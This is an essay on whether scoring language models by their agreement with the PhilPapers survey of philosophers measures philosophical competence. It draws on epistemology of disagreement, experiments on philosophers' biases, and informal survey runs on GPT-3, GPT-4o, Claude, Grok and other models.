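Helen Beebee (2018), in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*, agrees that philosophers know few of the answers, and thinks they should aim at something other than knowing them. Part of her case is that philosophers often choose between theories by weighing simplicity against common sense, and have no agreed way to do the weighing. Her example is a pair of characters invented by David and Stephanie Lewis, who argue about whether holes are material objects. Both see that saying yes makes for a simpler theory but offends common sense. They disagree about whether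 the simplicity is worth it, and nothing further they could discover would settle the matter.

Beebee also compares philosophers to a police team with two well-supported but incompatible reports of where a suspect lives. The team doesn't know where the suspect lives, and she thinks philosophers are in the same position on most large questions. She proposes that philosophers should aim to find out which combinations of views can withstand examination, and let each person settle on one of them. If philosophers are doing this, a survey measures how many have settled on each view, and a view with 40% support and one with 20% could both have passed every test philosophers know how to set.

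*Realism v Equilibrism about Philosophy* replies in defense of the more traditional view that philosophers aim to know the truth. Chalmers shares that view and suspects that most of his colleagues went into philosophy to find answers. But wanting the truth doesn't make philosophers better at finding it, so Beebee's doubts about their methods remain.

In *Oiling the Wheels of the Philosophy Machine*, Beebee (2025) argues that philosophers don't need to believe the views they defend. She holds that a theory's merit depends on whether it is coherent, plausible and able to meet objections, none of which depends on whether its author believes it. It may even be useful for a philosopher to defend a theory stubbornly when their peers reject it, because they will find the best version of it. The philosopher should still be committed to the theory, in the sense of being disposed to argue for it and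 answer for it.

The jury theorem is about voters who each try to pick the correct answer, and some philosophers may not have answered the surveys that way. Suppose a philosopher has spent twenty years defending the view that abstract objects exist, but privately gives it a 30% chance of being true. When a survey asks her view, she might say that she accepts it because she is known for it, or she might say that she is agnostic or leans the other way. Bourget and Chalmers asked respondents what they accept or lean toward, which sounds like a question about belief, and most people probably took it that way. Beebee's argument is about what philosophers are required to believe, and she has no data on how they fill in questionnaires. But if some respondents reported their commitments instead of their beliefs, part of the agreement in the results is agreement about which theories are worth working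 on.

### Experiments on philosophers

Some researchers have tested philosophers' reliability without knowing the right answers. They change something irrelevant to the truth, such as the order of the questions, and see whether the answers change.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented imaginary moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, academics from other fields, and non-academics. The cases concerned much-discussed distinctions between intended and merely foreseen harm, between doing something and letting it happen, and between careless acts that turn out badly and equally careless acts that do no damage. The order affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also had a substantial effect on which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, although one might expect philosophers to judge cases by their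 principles.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, tested whether philosophers' judgments are biased because they answer too quickly. They compared hundreds of academics who had a graduate degree in philosophy with academics whose degrees were in other subjects. Participants got two versions of the trolley problem, in varying order, and cases modelled on a puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the original puzzle, people tend to prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to a gamble with the same average result, but they tend to prefer the gamble when told that 400 will die under the safe programme. The philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics to the order or the wording. Making people wait and encouraging them to think about different ways of describing the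 case didn't reduce the effects, and neither did expertise on the issues.

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, philosophers' answers to the trolley problem differed by 11 percentage points between the two orders, though the leading answer was the same either way. On a question where the top two answers are three points apart, an effect of that size could decide which one earns the mark. But the trolley problem was an exception in that survey, so it would be wrong to assume that most answers shift this easily. What a philosopher read a minute ago probably has less effect on her view about God than on her reaction to an imaginary case.

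Philosophers who rely on judgments about cases already had a reply before these studies. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, calls it the "expertise defense". Until the early 2010s, nearly all such experiments had tested people without philosophical training, so they didn't show that trained philosophers would do as badly. According to Kevin Tobia and colleagues, the defence requires that philosophers' judgments differ from other people's and that irrelevant factors be less likely to influence them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results count against the second requirement, at least for the cases they used. Tobia and colleagues also cite a finding that extraversion can predict some of philosophers' judgments, though they describe the evidence so far as limited.

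Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, has defended these judgments differently. In Beebee's summary, he holds that philosophers judge imaginary cases with the ordinary ability to work out what would have happened if things had been different, as when someone says that she would have missed the bus if her alarm hadn't gone off. People are generally good at this. Williamson also thinks that trained philosophers disagree about imaginary cases less than beginners do. Beebee replies that she hasn't noticed this in the areas she works in, and that the ability doesn't help when philosophers disagree, because they have nothing like a bus timetable to settle the question.

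The experiments show that a philosophical education doesn't protect people from some well-known mistakes, but they don't show that it has no benefits. Someone can be as sensitive as anyone else to the order in which two trolley cases are presented and still be much better at noticing invalid arguments. A defender of the agreement score needs to appeal to this skill with arguments, which the experiments didn't test.

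### Two changes of mind

A field's past mistakes may also be evidence of how reliable it is. In the 1920s and 1930s, the logical positivists held that a statement has meaning only if experience can check it or it is true by definition. They used this test to dismiss much of traditional philosophy, including most arguments about God. Critics pointed out, among other things, that the test seems to fail its own standard. Hardly anyone now defends it in its original form, and Brennan reports that philosophers often cite its defeat as an example of progress.

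The second case is the distinction between truths of meaning and truths about the world. The American philosopher W. V. Quine attacked it in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" in 1951, and Chalmers says it was unpopular in the decades that followed. It had recovered by the 2009 survey, in which 65% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward it and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. Chalmers thinks its unpopularity had something to do with Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students, which makes Quine a plausible real example of an opinion leader.

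Both cases are imperfect evidence. Nobody surveyed philosophers in 1935 or 1960, so there are no percentages to compare with the later ones. The positivists may never have been a majority, and Chalmers uses them as an example of a group that agreed among themselves without persuading the rest of the profession. A reversal also doesn't show which side was right. If today's philosophers are right about positivism, then able people who agreed with each other and knew the arguments were badly wrong about a central question. But other philosophers found the mistake by arguing, which is to the profession's credit.

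Quine's article also attacked positivism, so it contributed to one change of opinion that lasted and another that didn't. Someone in 1960 probably couldn't have told the two apart by counting philosophers, and would have had to assess the arguments. Brennan gives a similar example from 1925, when Wilbur Urban, a former president of the American Philosophical Association, listed among the field's recent achievements that nobody was going back to Kant, though eighty years later many philosophers had done so.

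Most of the surveyed philosophers' answers changed little between 2009 and 2020. But opinions can be stable simply because the people who hold them rarely reconsider.

### Questions that may have no true answer

All of this assumes that there are true answers to find. Chalmers gives two reasons to doubt that, and thinks each explains only some of the disagreement. First, some subjects may contain no objective facts. He has some sympathy with this view of ethics and of certain questions about what exists. Second, some disputes may be verbal. One philosopher might use "free" to mean able to act on one's own reasons, while another uses it to mean that nothing in the past settled the choice. They can then disagree about whether people are free while both saying something true. Chalmers thinks many debates about free will are partly verbal in this way.

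If a dispute, such as the one about freedom, is purely verbal, a model that gives the leading answer has matched how most philosophers use a word. That is useful to know, since unusual usage is easy to misunderstand, but it isn't evidence about what freedom is. If there are no moral facts, agreement on a moral question means that the model has similar values to the philosophers who answered. Some developers may want that, but most would presumably want to match a much wider group than philosophy professors.

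Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the jury theorem doesn't require moral facts that are independent of human beings. It is enough if a society has somehow made certain things right or wrong before anyone votes. Philosophers' answers could then be evidence about what their society's standards imply. But the facts can't depend on the vote itself, because then the majority would automatically be right and nobody could learn anything from its agreement.

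The surveys include a question on whether there are objective moral facts. In 2020, 62% of respondents favoured the view that there are, well ahead of any other answer. A scorer who marks a model's other moral answers as right or wrong has normally already assumed that view.

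## What an agreement score rewards

Suppose philosophical questions have true answers. Even without knowing them, we can work out which kinds of model would get a high agreement score and whether the most competent model would be one of them. But we need a rule for turning a model's answers into a number.

### Two scoring rules

The simplest rule, the match rule, scores a model by the fraction of questions on which it gives philosophers' most common answer. The share rule instead averages the share of philosophers who hold the model's answer to each question. In 2020, 66.9% of philosophers chose atheism and 18.9% chose theism. An answer of atheism therefore scores 1 under the match rule and 0.669 under the share rule, while an answer of theism scores 0 and 0.189.

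Researchers already use something like the share rule for AI systems that label data. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test for when a language model can replace annotators, the people who sort texts or images into categories. For such tasks, the test leaves out one annotator at a time and calculates what fraction of the others chose the model's label. If the model agrees with the others about as well as the omitted annotator does, or better, that counts in favour of using the model.

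The two rules differ most on close questions. On the ten questions from 2020 that range from the external world to the meaning of life, a model that always gives the leading answer scores 100% under the match rule and 56.7% under the share rule. If it switches to the second most popular answer on abstract objects, ethical theory and the meaning of life, its score falls to 70% under the match rule but only to 55.8% under the share rule.

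Under both rules, a model gets the highest possible score by always giving the leading answer. This holds for the share rule because no answer to a question has more support than the leading one. A model that looks up the leading answers, which I'll call a copyist, needs no philosophical ability. It would also score far higher than the philosophers, who on average gave about 14.5 of the 30 leading answers in 2009.

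Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, point out that individual annotators often disagree with the majority too, so it's hard to judge a model's score without knowing how people would score. Like Calderon and colleagues, they therefore compare the model with a typical human. But a model that just copies the most popular label does well in that comparison, because when one annotator is left out, the most popular label among the rest agrees with them at least as well as the left-out annotator's label could. Calderon and colleagues say that their test, unlike the usual measures, can show that a model is better than the humans, but "better" here means only that the model is closer to the group.

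That may be enough when human judgment defines the correct label, as Omar and colleagues say it does in many of these tasks. People can't collectively be wrong about which reply they prefer, but they can be wrong about whether God exists.

### The yes-or-no case

The simplest case is a survey of yes-or-no questions. Let q be the chance that the leading answer to a question is true, and p the chance that the model's answer is true. Assume for now that the model is independent of the philosophers, so it is equally likely to be right whether or not they are.

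The model agrees with the philosophers when both are right, which has a chance of p × q, or when both are wrong, which has a chance of (1 − p) × (1 − q). With only two options, two wrong answers always match. The expected score under the match rule is therefore pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula for how often two people will agree.

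The table shows the expected scores of four models. The copyist isn't independent, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

| Model | q = 0.9 | q = 0.7 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Is right 70% of the time | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Is always right | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Copies the leading answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

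If q is 0.7, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.58, and a perfect model scores 0.70. The copyist scores 1.00, although it is also right only 70% of the time. If q is 0.4, the coin-flipper beats the perfect model, and a model that is wrong about everything beats them both, scoring 0.60.

Even when q is above one half, the score responds weakly to improvement. At q = 0.7, a model that improves from 60% to 80% correct raises its expected score only from 0.54 to 0.62. On a survey of 30 questions, luck typically moves a score about nine percentage points up or down, so this improvement would be easy to miss.

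The share rule has the same problem. Suppose every leading answer has 65% support and its rival has 35%. If 70% of the leading answers are true, a perfect model averages 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35, or 0.56, while the copyist averages 0.65.

### Agreeing too much

A perfect model gives the leading answer exactly when that answer is true, so its score under the match rule is q. A model can only score higher by giving some leading answers that are false.

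Suppose a survey has 100 questions, the leading answer is true on 70 of them, and a model gives the leading answer on 85. At most 70 of those 85 answers can be true, so the model must give the same false answer as the philosophers on at least 15 questions. More generally, if a model's score is A and the proportion of leading answers that are true is q, the model shares the field's errors on a proportion of at least A − q of the questions. This follows from counting alone, so it holds for any number of options and whether or not the model is independent.

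The agreement score is also a poor measure of accuracy. If the 100 questions are yes-or-no, the model with 85 leading answers disagrees with the philosophers on 15 questions. It has 85 true answers if it is right on all 15, and 55 if it is wrong on all 15. The copyist has 70 true answers and a perfect agreement score.

In practice, nobody knows q. If a view's chance of being true equals its share of support, as Brennan supposed for the sake of argument, then about 48% of the leading answers from 2009 are true, and a model that got every question right would score about 48%. Somebody with more faith in philosophers might put q at 80%. When a new version of a model scores 75%, up from 60%, its developer can't tell from the score whether the model has corrected its own mistakes or adopted philosophers' mistakes.

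### Whether imitators find the test harder

A test separates competent models from imitators only if imitators are less likely to pass it. The likelihood ratio measures this as the chance that a competent model passes divided by the chance that an imitator does. When a model passes, the odds that it is competent rather than an imitator are multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 10, passing is good evidence of competence. If it's 1, passing is no evidence, and if it's below 1, passing makes it more likely that the model is an imitator.

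Suppose a test has 30 yes-or-no questions, q is 0.7, and the pass mark is 21. A model is equally likely to be one of three kinds: a competent reasoner that is independently right 90% of the time, a guesser, or a copyist. The competent reasoner has a 66% chance of matching each leading answer, so it passes about 40% of the time. The guesser passes about 2% of the time, and the copyist always passes.

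Passing therefore multiplies the odds of competence against guessing by about 19, but reduces the odds of competence against copying to 0.4 times their previous value. The chance that the model is competent falls from one in three before the test to about 28% after it passes, and the chance that it is a copyist is then about 70%.

A stricter pass mark makes this worse. If the pass mark is 27, the competent model passes about three times in a thousand. The copyist passes every time whatever the mark, so no pass mark can favour the competent model. A high score is reassuring only if copyists are rare, which depends on how easily real models can learn philosophers' opinions.

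Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how much weight a novice should give to the number of experts on each side of a dispute. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A follower's agreement adds nothing to the guru's opinion, even though the follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. The same is true of someone who follows the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, if they are just as likely to follow when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Likewise, if a model is just as likely to give the leading answer when it is false as when it is true, its agreement is not evidence that it can tell true answers from false ones.

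Goldman also distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether people have free will, from secondary questions about the evidence and what prominent people in the field think of it. He allows that someone who knows a lot about only the secondary questions may count as an expert in a weak sense. An expert in the strong sense also has many true beliefs about the primary questions and the skill to deal with new ones. A copyist knows which views are popular, which is part of the answer to the secondary questions.

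Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can have of someone's expertise. Few people can work out the date of a distant eclipse, but anyone can look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. It's hard to think of a similar observation that would let anyone check whether compatibilism is true.

### Most dissent is probably mistaken

A defender of the score might accept all this and point out that most models that disagree with philosophers don't reason better than they do. For a weak reasoner, agreement is a good sign. Suppose q is 0.8 and an independent model is right 60% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, the model has an 86% chance of being right when it agrees with the philosophers and only a 27% chance when it disagrees. Someone who has to rely on a model like this should trust its answer much more when it agrees.

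Kurvers and colleagues provide some evidence for this reply. They studied 101 radiologists reading mammograms, 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions, 90 people forecasting geopolitical events, and 99 people saying which of two cities was larger. The right answers were available in each case, and the people who agreed most with the others in their group also tended to be the most accurate. The rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.56 for the radiologists and 0.83 or 0.84 for the other three groups, and about 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify good performers. The best performers tended to give the same answers, while the worst were wrong in many different ways.

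The work by Kurvers and colleagues is probably the best empirical case for measuring competence by agreement. But the method works only if people in the group are right more than half the time on average. Kurvers and colleagues could check that, and nobody can check it for philosophers. The method also failed on what they call "wicked" cases, where the majority was wrong. People who got those cases right didn't agree with the others more than people who got them wrong did.

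They also warn that the link can break down if some people's answers are more closely correlated than others'. They found no sign of this in their data, but someone who copies answers would be an extreme example. The radiologists were trying to diagnose cancer, and the study would have been different if some had been paid to guess what the others would say.

The reply also stops working once a model is good enough. In the yes-or-no case, when an independent model disagrees with philosophers' leading answer, it is more likely to be right than wrong if p is greater than q. If q is still 0.8 but the model is right 95% of the time, it has an 83% chance of being right when it disagrees. So agreement is a good sign until a model becomes better at philosophy than philosophers' leading answers, after which dissent is. Evaluators would therefore need to know how good the model is before they could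 interpret its score.

For wicked cases, Kurvers and colleagues mention another method, which selects answers that are more popular than people predicted. The metasurvey collected philosophers' predictions for the 2009 survey. For example, the method would favour the distinction between truths of meaning and truths about the world, which was more popular than philosophers expected. It might produce a better answer key, but a model could copy that key just as easily.

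### A check for gross error

The score is more useful for finding very bad models than for finding good ones, particularly on questions where philosophers almost all agree. Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether every justified true belief is knowledge, and the leading answer to each has a 97% chance of being true. A model that is independently right 90% of the time would match the leading answer on five or fewer questions only about 0.4% of the time, while a guesser would do so 62% of the time. A score that low multiplies the odds that the model is guessing, rather than 90% accurate, by about 145.

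A failure on this test is worth investigating, but a pass shows much less, because a system that merely copies philosophers' answers would pass too. Only some of the survey's questions are suitable for the test. Of the ten from 2020, the question about the external world has the most agreement, and even there the leading answer has less than 80% support. Omar and colleagues similarly recommend their test only where human annotators agree clearly more than chance would explain, because otherwise there may be no shared judgment for the model to match.

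One strange answer is not enough reason to worry about a model. In *Philosophical Renegades*, Frances lists claims that professional philosophers have sincerely defended, including that there are no baseballs (only particles arranged in the shape of a baseball), that nothing is morally wrong, and that twice two isn't four. He says that the people who defend such views are among the best in the profession. But they presumably agree with their colleagues about most other things, and they have arguments for their strange views. If a model gives ten strange answers, the scorer should first check that it understood the questions and the answer format, then ask for its reasons.

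### Knowing an answer and understanding it

So far a copyist with a q of 0.7 has been as good as anyone else who is right 70% of the time. One might think it lacks something even when it is right. Philosophers have discussed this mainly in connection with moral testimony, which is learning from someone else that an action is right or wrong. Most people happily rely on others for train times, but it seems odd to rely only on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong.

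Hills (2013) discusses several explanations of this in *Moral Testimony*. Routley (2024), in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, summarises Hills's own explanation, which is that people who simply defer don't acquire the moral understanding they need to be virtuous and to act in a morally worthy way. On Hills's account, understanding is a set of abilities, such as the ability to give and follow moral explanations and draw moral conclusions. According to Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, most recent work shares her assumption that moral understanding consists in understanding why something is so.

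An answer key gives the same mark to two students who both say it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five people. Suppose one heard this from her tutor, and the other thinks it's wrong because the man would be used as a tool for saving the others. If the man instead volunteers to jump, the second student can work out whether her reason still applies, while the first has to go back to her tutor.

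Some philosophers think Hills asks too much. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that her account is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters, and that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. Even on this view, a memorised list of verdicts isn't enough, because it doesn't provide that ability. A 2013 blog post, *testimony and moral understanding*, grants that testimony gives people knowledge at best, but objects that this only makes testimony less than ideal and doesn't show that people would be better off ignoring it when it is reliable.

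That objection seems right about most users. Someone deciding whether to move her mother into care may reasonably prefer a correct answer from a system that doesn't understand it to a wrong answer reached through careful reasoning. Hills's concern with virtue also has less force for questions about time or abstract objects, where nobody's character is at stake.

Philosophical competence includes being able to answer new questions, where a model that only copies philosophers' verdicts has none to copy. This is a practical reason to care about understanding, whatever its connection with virtue. Caring about understanding is compatible with learning from others. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential. A model may have learned from philosophers' arguments as well as their verdicts, and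 be able to apply those arguments to other questions. The agreement score doesn't distinguish this model from one that learned only the verdicts.

### Disagreeing with people who know more

Even competent reasoners may have reason to defer to others. Frances describes a man who learned at school that Jupiter has fewer than ten moons. A large proportion of astronomers have since concluded, independently of one another, that it has over 200. The man knows this and admits that they have all his evidence and much more, but he thinks they must be wrong because 200 moons sounds absurd. Frances says that even if the man is right, he doesn't know it. Frances thinks many philosophers are in a similar position when they hold firm opinions outside their specialty. He calls them "renegades", meaning that they disagree with people they know to be better informed, more intelligent and at least as careful.

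In a later paper, Frances, in *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?*, turns to philosophers who hold a minority view, which he defines as one that the relevant specialists reject by about four to one or more. He considers five excuses they might give. They may think that:

- they have conclusive evidence that most specialists lack or have misjudged
- the very best specialists agree with them
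- most of the apparent disagreement isn't real
- bias or selection has distorted the field's judgment
- they are better judges of this particular question than nearly all the specialists who reject their view

Frances thinks each excuse is sometimes true but usually isn't, and that people rarely have good reason to believe it. He accepts that selection effects exist, and thinks one explains why so many philosophers of religion are theists. But he argues that if bias often led specialists to reject views that the evidence supports, the whole profession would have to be terrible at weighing evidence. It would then be surprising if the dissenters, who are mostly average members of the same profession, had weighed it well.

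If Frances is right, a human philosopher who gives many unpopular answers is usually making a mistake, at least where the margins are this large. But the margins are often smaller. The leading answer is at least four times as popular as the next one on only three of the ten questions from 2020 (the external world, scientific theories and the trolley problem). His argument also relies on what is usually true of people. He calls it an empirical question how often a dissenter is a better judge than the specialists. One can't assume the answer for an AI system if the score is meant to measure how good a judge the system is.

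A competent AI might nevertheless accept Frances's advice. It was probably trained on text about the surveys, and it may reasonably conclude that hundreds of philosophers are more likely to be right than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement also suggests that people should probably become less confident in a view when they learn that a large number and percentage of their peers or superiors disagree with it. An AI that defers for this reason will get a high score because it is competent.

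This is a good objection to treating every high score as a sign of imitation, but it doesn't make the score a useful test. If competent models all defer, they pass as often as models that copy, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence of which kind a model is.

Deferring to philosophers is also different from repeating what they said in 2020. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that to defer completely to an adviser is, roughly, to believe what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. Suppose a model has found a new objection to compatibilism. To defer in Elga's sense, it has to predict what philosophers would think once they had heard the objection. The survey doesn't record that, and their answer might well differ from the leading one. Elga separately recommends giving the conclusions of people who count as one's equals the same weight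 as one's own. A model that did this would often end up undecided, and most answer keys give no credit for that.

Deference also makes a model less useful as a second opinion. Goldman describes two ways in which a second expert's agreement can add something. The expert can investigate the matter separately, or can look for flaws in the first expert's reasons and find none. A model could do the second with philosophers' arguments, and its agreement would then add something. To find out whether it has, one can ask it to assess the arguments before it takes the survey into account, and ask separately for its final view.

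### What dissenters are for

A field may need dissenters even if most of them are wrong. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for this in *On Liberty* in 1859. An unpopular opinion may be true or partly true. Even if it is completely false, people who never have to answer it tend to hold the true opinion as a prejudice, without much grasp of the reasons for it. This last point is close to Hills's concern about understanding.

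Dissent also helps outsiders judge a consensus. If philosophers would all have kept quiet about an error, their silence is little evidence that there isn't one. Under Goldman's condition, a second person's agreement counts only if that person would have been less likely to agree had the first person been wrong. A few visible objectors can therefore make a consensus more convincing, since they suggest that people in the field speak up when they disagree. Beebee's stubborn philosopher, who defends an unpopular theory until she has found its best version, helps outsiders in this way even if the theory is false.

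Still, an AI system shouldn't disagree for the sake of it. A model that rejects the leading answer at random contributes nothing to philosophy, and Frances would rightly call most of its opinions unreasonable. But under the match rule, a model that finds a real mistake in the leading answer loses a point, just as it would for a blunder. In the decades after Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths about the world, a model that defended the distinction would probably have lost a point, but by 2009 it would have gained one for the same answer.

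Selecting models by their agreement scores could also affect later surveys. Developers would tend to keep the versions that match the most popular answers, and philosophers who consult those models would encounter the same answers again, perhaps with good arguments for them. Some of the agreement among philosophers in the next survey would then be a result of the previous survey.

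## What language models say when they take the survey

Since late 2022, several people have given the PhilPapers questions to language models, mostly out of curiosity, and published the answers. Their tests were informal, usually with one prompt and at most a few runs, but the results are probably the most direct evidence of how models would do on an agreement score, and of whether they answer more like independent reasoners or copyists.

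### GPT-3 and the 2009 questions

The experiment in *What does AI believe in?* took place over three days in December 2022. The experimenter gave four OpenAI models the 30 questions from the 2009 survey, in the form "Which stance about free will is more persuasive: compatibilism, libertarianism, or no free will?" If a model didn't choose a stance, the experimenter asked which was more "rationally justified" instead.

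The largest model, a version of GPT-3 called text-davinci-003, matched the philosophers on 53% of the questions. The figure rises to 90% if questions where either side was undecided also count as matches, which leaves disagreements only about aesthetic value, truth and zombies. But the paper lists only ten questions (33%) on which the model and the philosophers favoured the same view. The 53% seems to include questions where the philosophers' entry in the key was "other" and the model gave no definite answer either. The score for the same set of answers therefore depends on how the scorer treats indecision.

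Small changes of wording also changed the model's answers. Three of the ten matches, on the mind, moral judgment and science, appeared only when the experimenter asked about rational justification. The model seemed to be answering about film zombies, so the experimenter added the word "philosophical" to the question. Its answer then changed from "metaphysically possible" to "inconceivable". The most common answer among philosophers is between the two, that zombies are conceivable but not metaphysically possible.

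The answers from one of the smaller models favoured theism and deontology, and the paper suggests that more complex models agree more with philosophers. Four models are too few to show that. The paper warns that rewording a question might change the answer, at least for the weaker models. All four models are long obsolete, and the experiment is now mainly useful for what it shows about scoring.

### Five models in January 2025

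Two years later, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* compared DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 on the 40 main questions from 2020. All five models accepted compatibilism, moral realism and physicalism, and chose to switch in the trolley problem. Most philosophers also hold each of these views, but the majorities are not large enough to make unanimity likely. For example, 52% of philosophers favour physicalism, so five picked at random would all favour it only about 4% of the time.

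The models agreed with each other just as much on some questions that split philosophers almost evenly. GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok all answered that the meaning of life is subjective, a view that led among philosophers by 33% to 32%. All four also answered that moral judgments motivate by themselves, although philosophers' most popular answer depends on which group of them one counts. The four models gave the same answer, sometimes with qualifications, to at least 24 of the 40 questions.

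Ethical theory was an exception, as the five models gave four different answers. GPT-4o and Claude favoured virtue ethics, Grok favoured consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter), DeepSeek favoured deontology, and Gemini combined consequentialism and deontology.

### Five runs per model in February 2026

A public dashboard launched in February 2026 compares models' answers to the 2020 survey with philosophers' answers. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Grok 3, and each took the survey five times on its default settings.

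In every run, every model accepted a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience), chose to switch the trolley, and chose not to push the man off the footbridge. The models also chose one box in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, much more often than philosophers do.

The largest reported gaps were on more specialised questions. The models favoured revising racial categories in 83% of runs, compared with 32% of philosophers, and deflationary realism in 83% of runs, compared with 28% of philosophers. Deflationary realism is roughly the view that things such as numbers exist but that this isn't a deep claim about reality. The models also accepted in 90% of runs that there is a hard problem of consciousness, a special difficulty in explaining why physical processes come with experience. Among philosophers, 62% accepted this.

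None of these three questions is among the 40 main ones, so most of the human answers came from people who volunteered to answer extra questions. That could shift the human figures somewhat, but it can't plausibly explain a 50-point gap.

The models' percentages need more caution, because five runs of one model are closer to one person answering five times than to five people. If the pool had six models, for example, 83% would be 25 of 30 answers, which could mean that five models always gave that answer and the sixth never did.

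The models also leaned toward the view that there is little philosophical knowledge, while philosophers leaned toward there being a lot. This difference would lower the models' agreement scores, which is awkward because the case for scoring models against philosophers depends on philosophers knowing a fair amount.

### Freeborn's test

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, also gave the 2020 survey to a range of models. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* quotes him as finding that the models "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree". The agreement surprised him because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different.

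Freeborn also found that the models' answers differed from philosophers' on some questions. Their answers favoured explaining ethical concepts in terms of reasons rather than value, and favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. The answers tended to fit views common among "Bayesian rationalists", who treat beliefs as probabilities to update on evidence, and effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

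The lean against eating meat doesn't show up in the comparison from January 2025. GPT-4o chose veganism and Claude chose vegetarianism, but Gemini and Grok chose omnivorism. The models may have changed since then, or the difference may come from the prompts.

Freeborn is wary of calling any of these answers beliefs. He says that models often play a role the prompt suggests, and that their answers may be inconsistent or shift under pressure in a conversation. He still thinks the surveys reveal something about the views models express in typical conversations with users.

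### Why models would agree where philosophers don't

One explanation is that the models learn from much the same text. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes language models as mainly retrospective, because their output reflects the distribution of views in the text they were trained on. This explains which answers are popular, but not why minority views are missing from the models' answers. If a third of the relevant text defended objective meaning in life, one might expect about a third of the models' answers to do so.

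The minorities may disappear because a survey allows only one answer and a model tends to give the most likely one. Suppose that "subjective" is slightly more common than "objective" in writing about the meaning of life, and that every company trains on roughly the same writing. Each model might then answer "subjective" nearly every time, even though the writing is almost evenly split. If so, the models' agreement is weak evidence.

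The maker of the dashboard explains one result differently, suggesting that models may accept a priori knowledge so readily because they arguably have no senses. But the four models from 2025 also favoured empiricism, and GPT-4o's reason was that knowledge "comes primarily from sensory experience and observation". A system reflecting on its own situation would be unlikely to give that reason, but it is common in human writing about knowledge.

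The evidence about the lean toward effective altruism is better. In May 2026, somebody asked seven models from four companies, some of them in more than one configuration, where they would donate money if they had any. Seven of the ten answers relied on the principles of effective altruism or favourably cited frameworks or organisations associated with it. Claude showed the tendency no more strongly than ChatGPT or Gemini, and another person got similar answers in English from Chinese models. One developer's taste therefore seems unlikely to be the cause.

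The best explanation seems to be one that a reader of those results offered. Few people ask where to give money without already having a cause or community in mind, and effective altruists probably wrote much of the good text that asks the question that way. A model that gives the usual answer will therefore sound like an effective altruist. When the same reader wrote as a parent who had just taken a son to hospital and now wanted to help others, Gemini's answers contained no effective altruist ideas.

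The same could be true of the PhilPapers questions. Almost nobody asks "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" outside philosophy. A model given this question will probably draw on introductions to the subject, and perhaps on discussions of the survey, so its answer may not predict well how it would talk about the mind with a worried patient or a programmer.

### What developers and prompts contribute

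Developers also shape models after the first stage of training, by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. If all developers reward answers that sound moderate and well informed, models would agree even more. This training can also make models differ more. Tunguz's *Godless hippies* found 25 models far apart on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about matters such as religion and family. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, were at opposite ends of the scale from traditional to secular values, while DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o were almost in the same place. Tunguz attributes the similarities to shared training data and similar human labellers, and the differences to what each developer did afterwards.

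Models don't agree about everything, so their agreement on philosophical questions needs a more specific explanation than general similarity. The language of a question may also affect the answers. When researchers had models describe well-known political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, the moral judgments in the same model's descriptions varied with the language.

Freeborn mentions system prompts as another possible influence. These are instructions that a company or app gives the model before the user's question, normally without the user seeing them. They don't seem to explain the answers about charity, because the results were much the same when someone repeated that question through a service that bypasses the companies' own apps and users' personal settings. It is less clear whether system prompts explain the PhilPapers answers.

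The wording of the request could matter more. In the 2025 comparison, each model was asked how it would answer "if you had opinions", which invites it to invent a character who has some. A natural choice is a reasonable, well-read person, who might well accept compatibilism and scientific realism. In the 2022 experiment, models were asked which view was more persuasive, which is closer to asking for an assessment. The two studies can't show how much the wording matters, because they also used different models. A researcher would have to give the same model both prompts, many times each, to find out.

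### Whether the answers stay the same

Even five identical answers don't establish that a model's answer is stable, because a model that gives an answer 80% of the time will give it in all five runs about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Some answers on the dashboard also vary between runs. For example, GPT-4o rejected immortality in four runs out of five.

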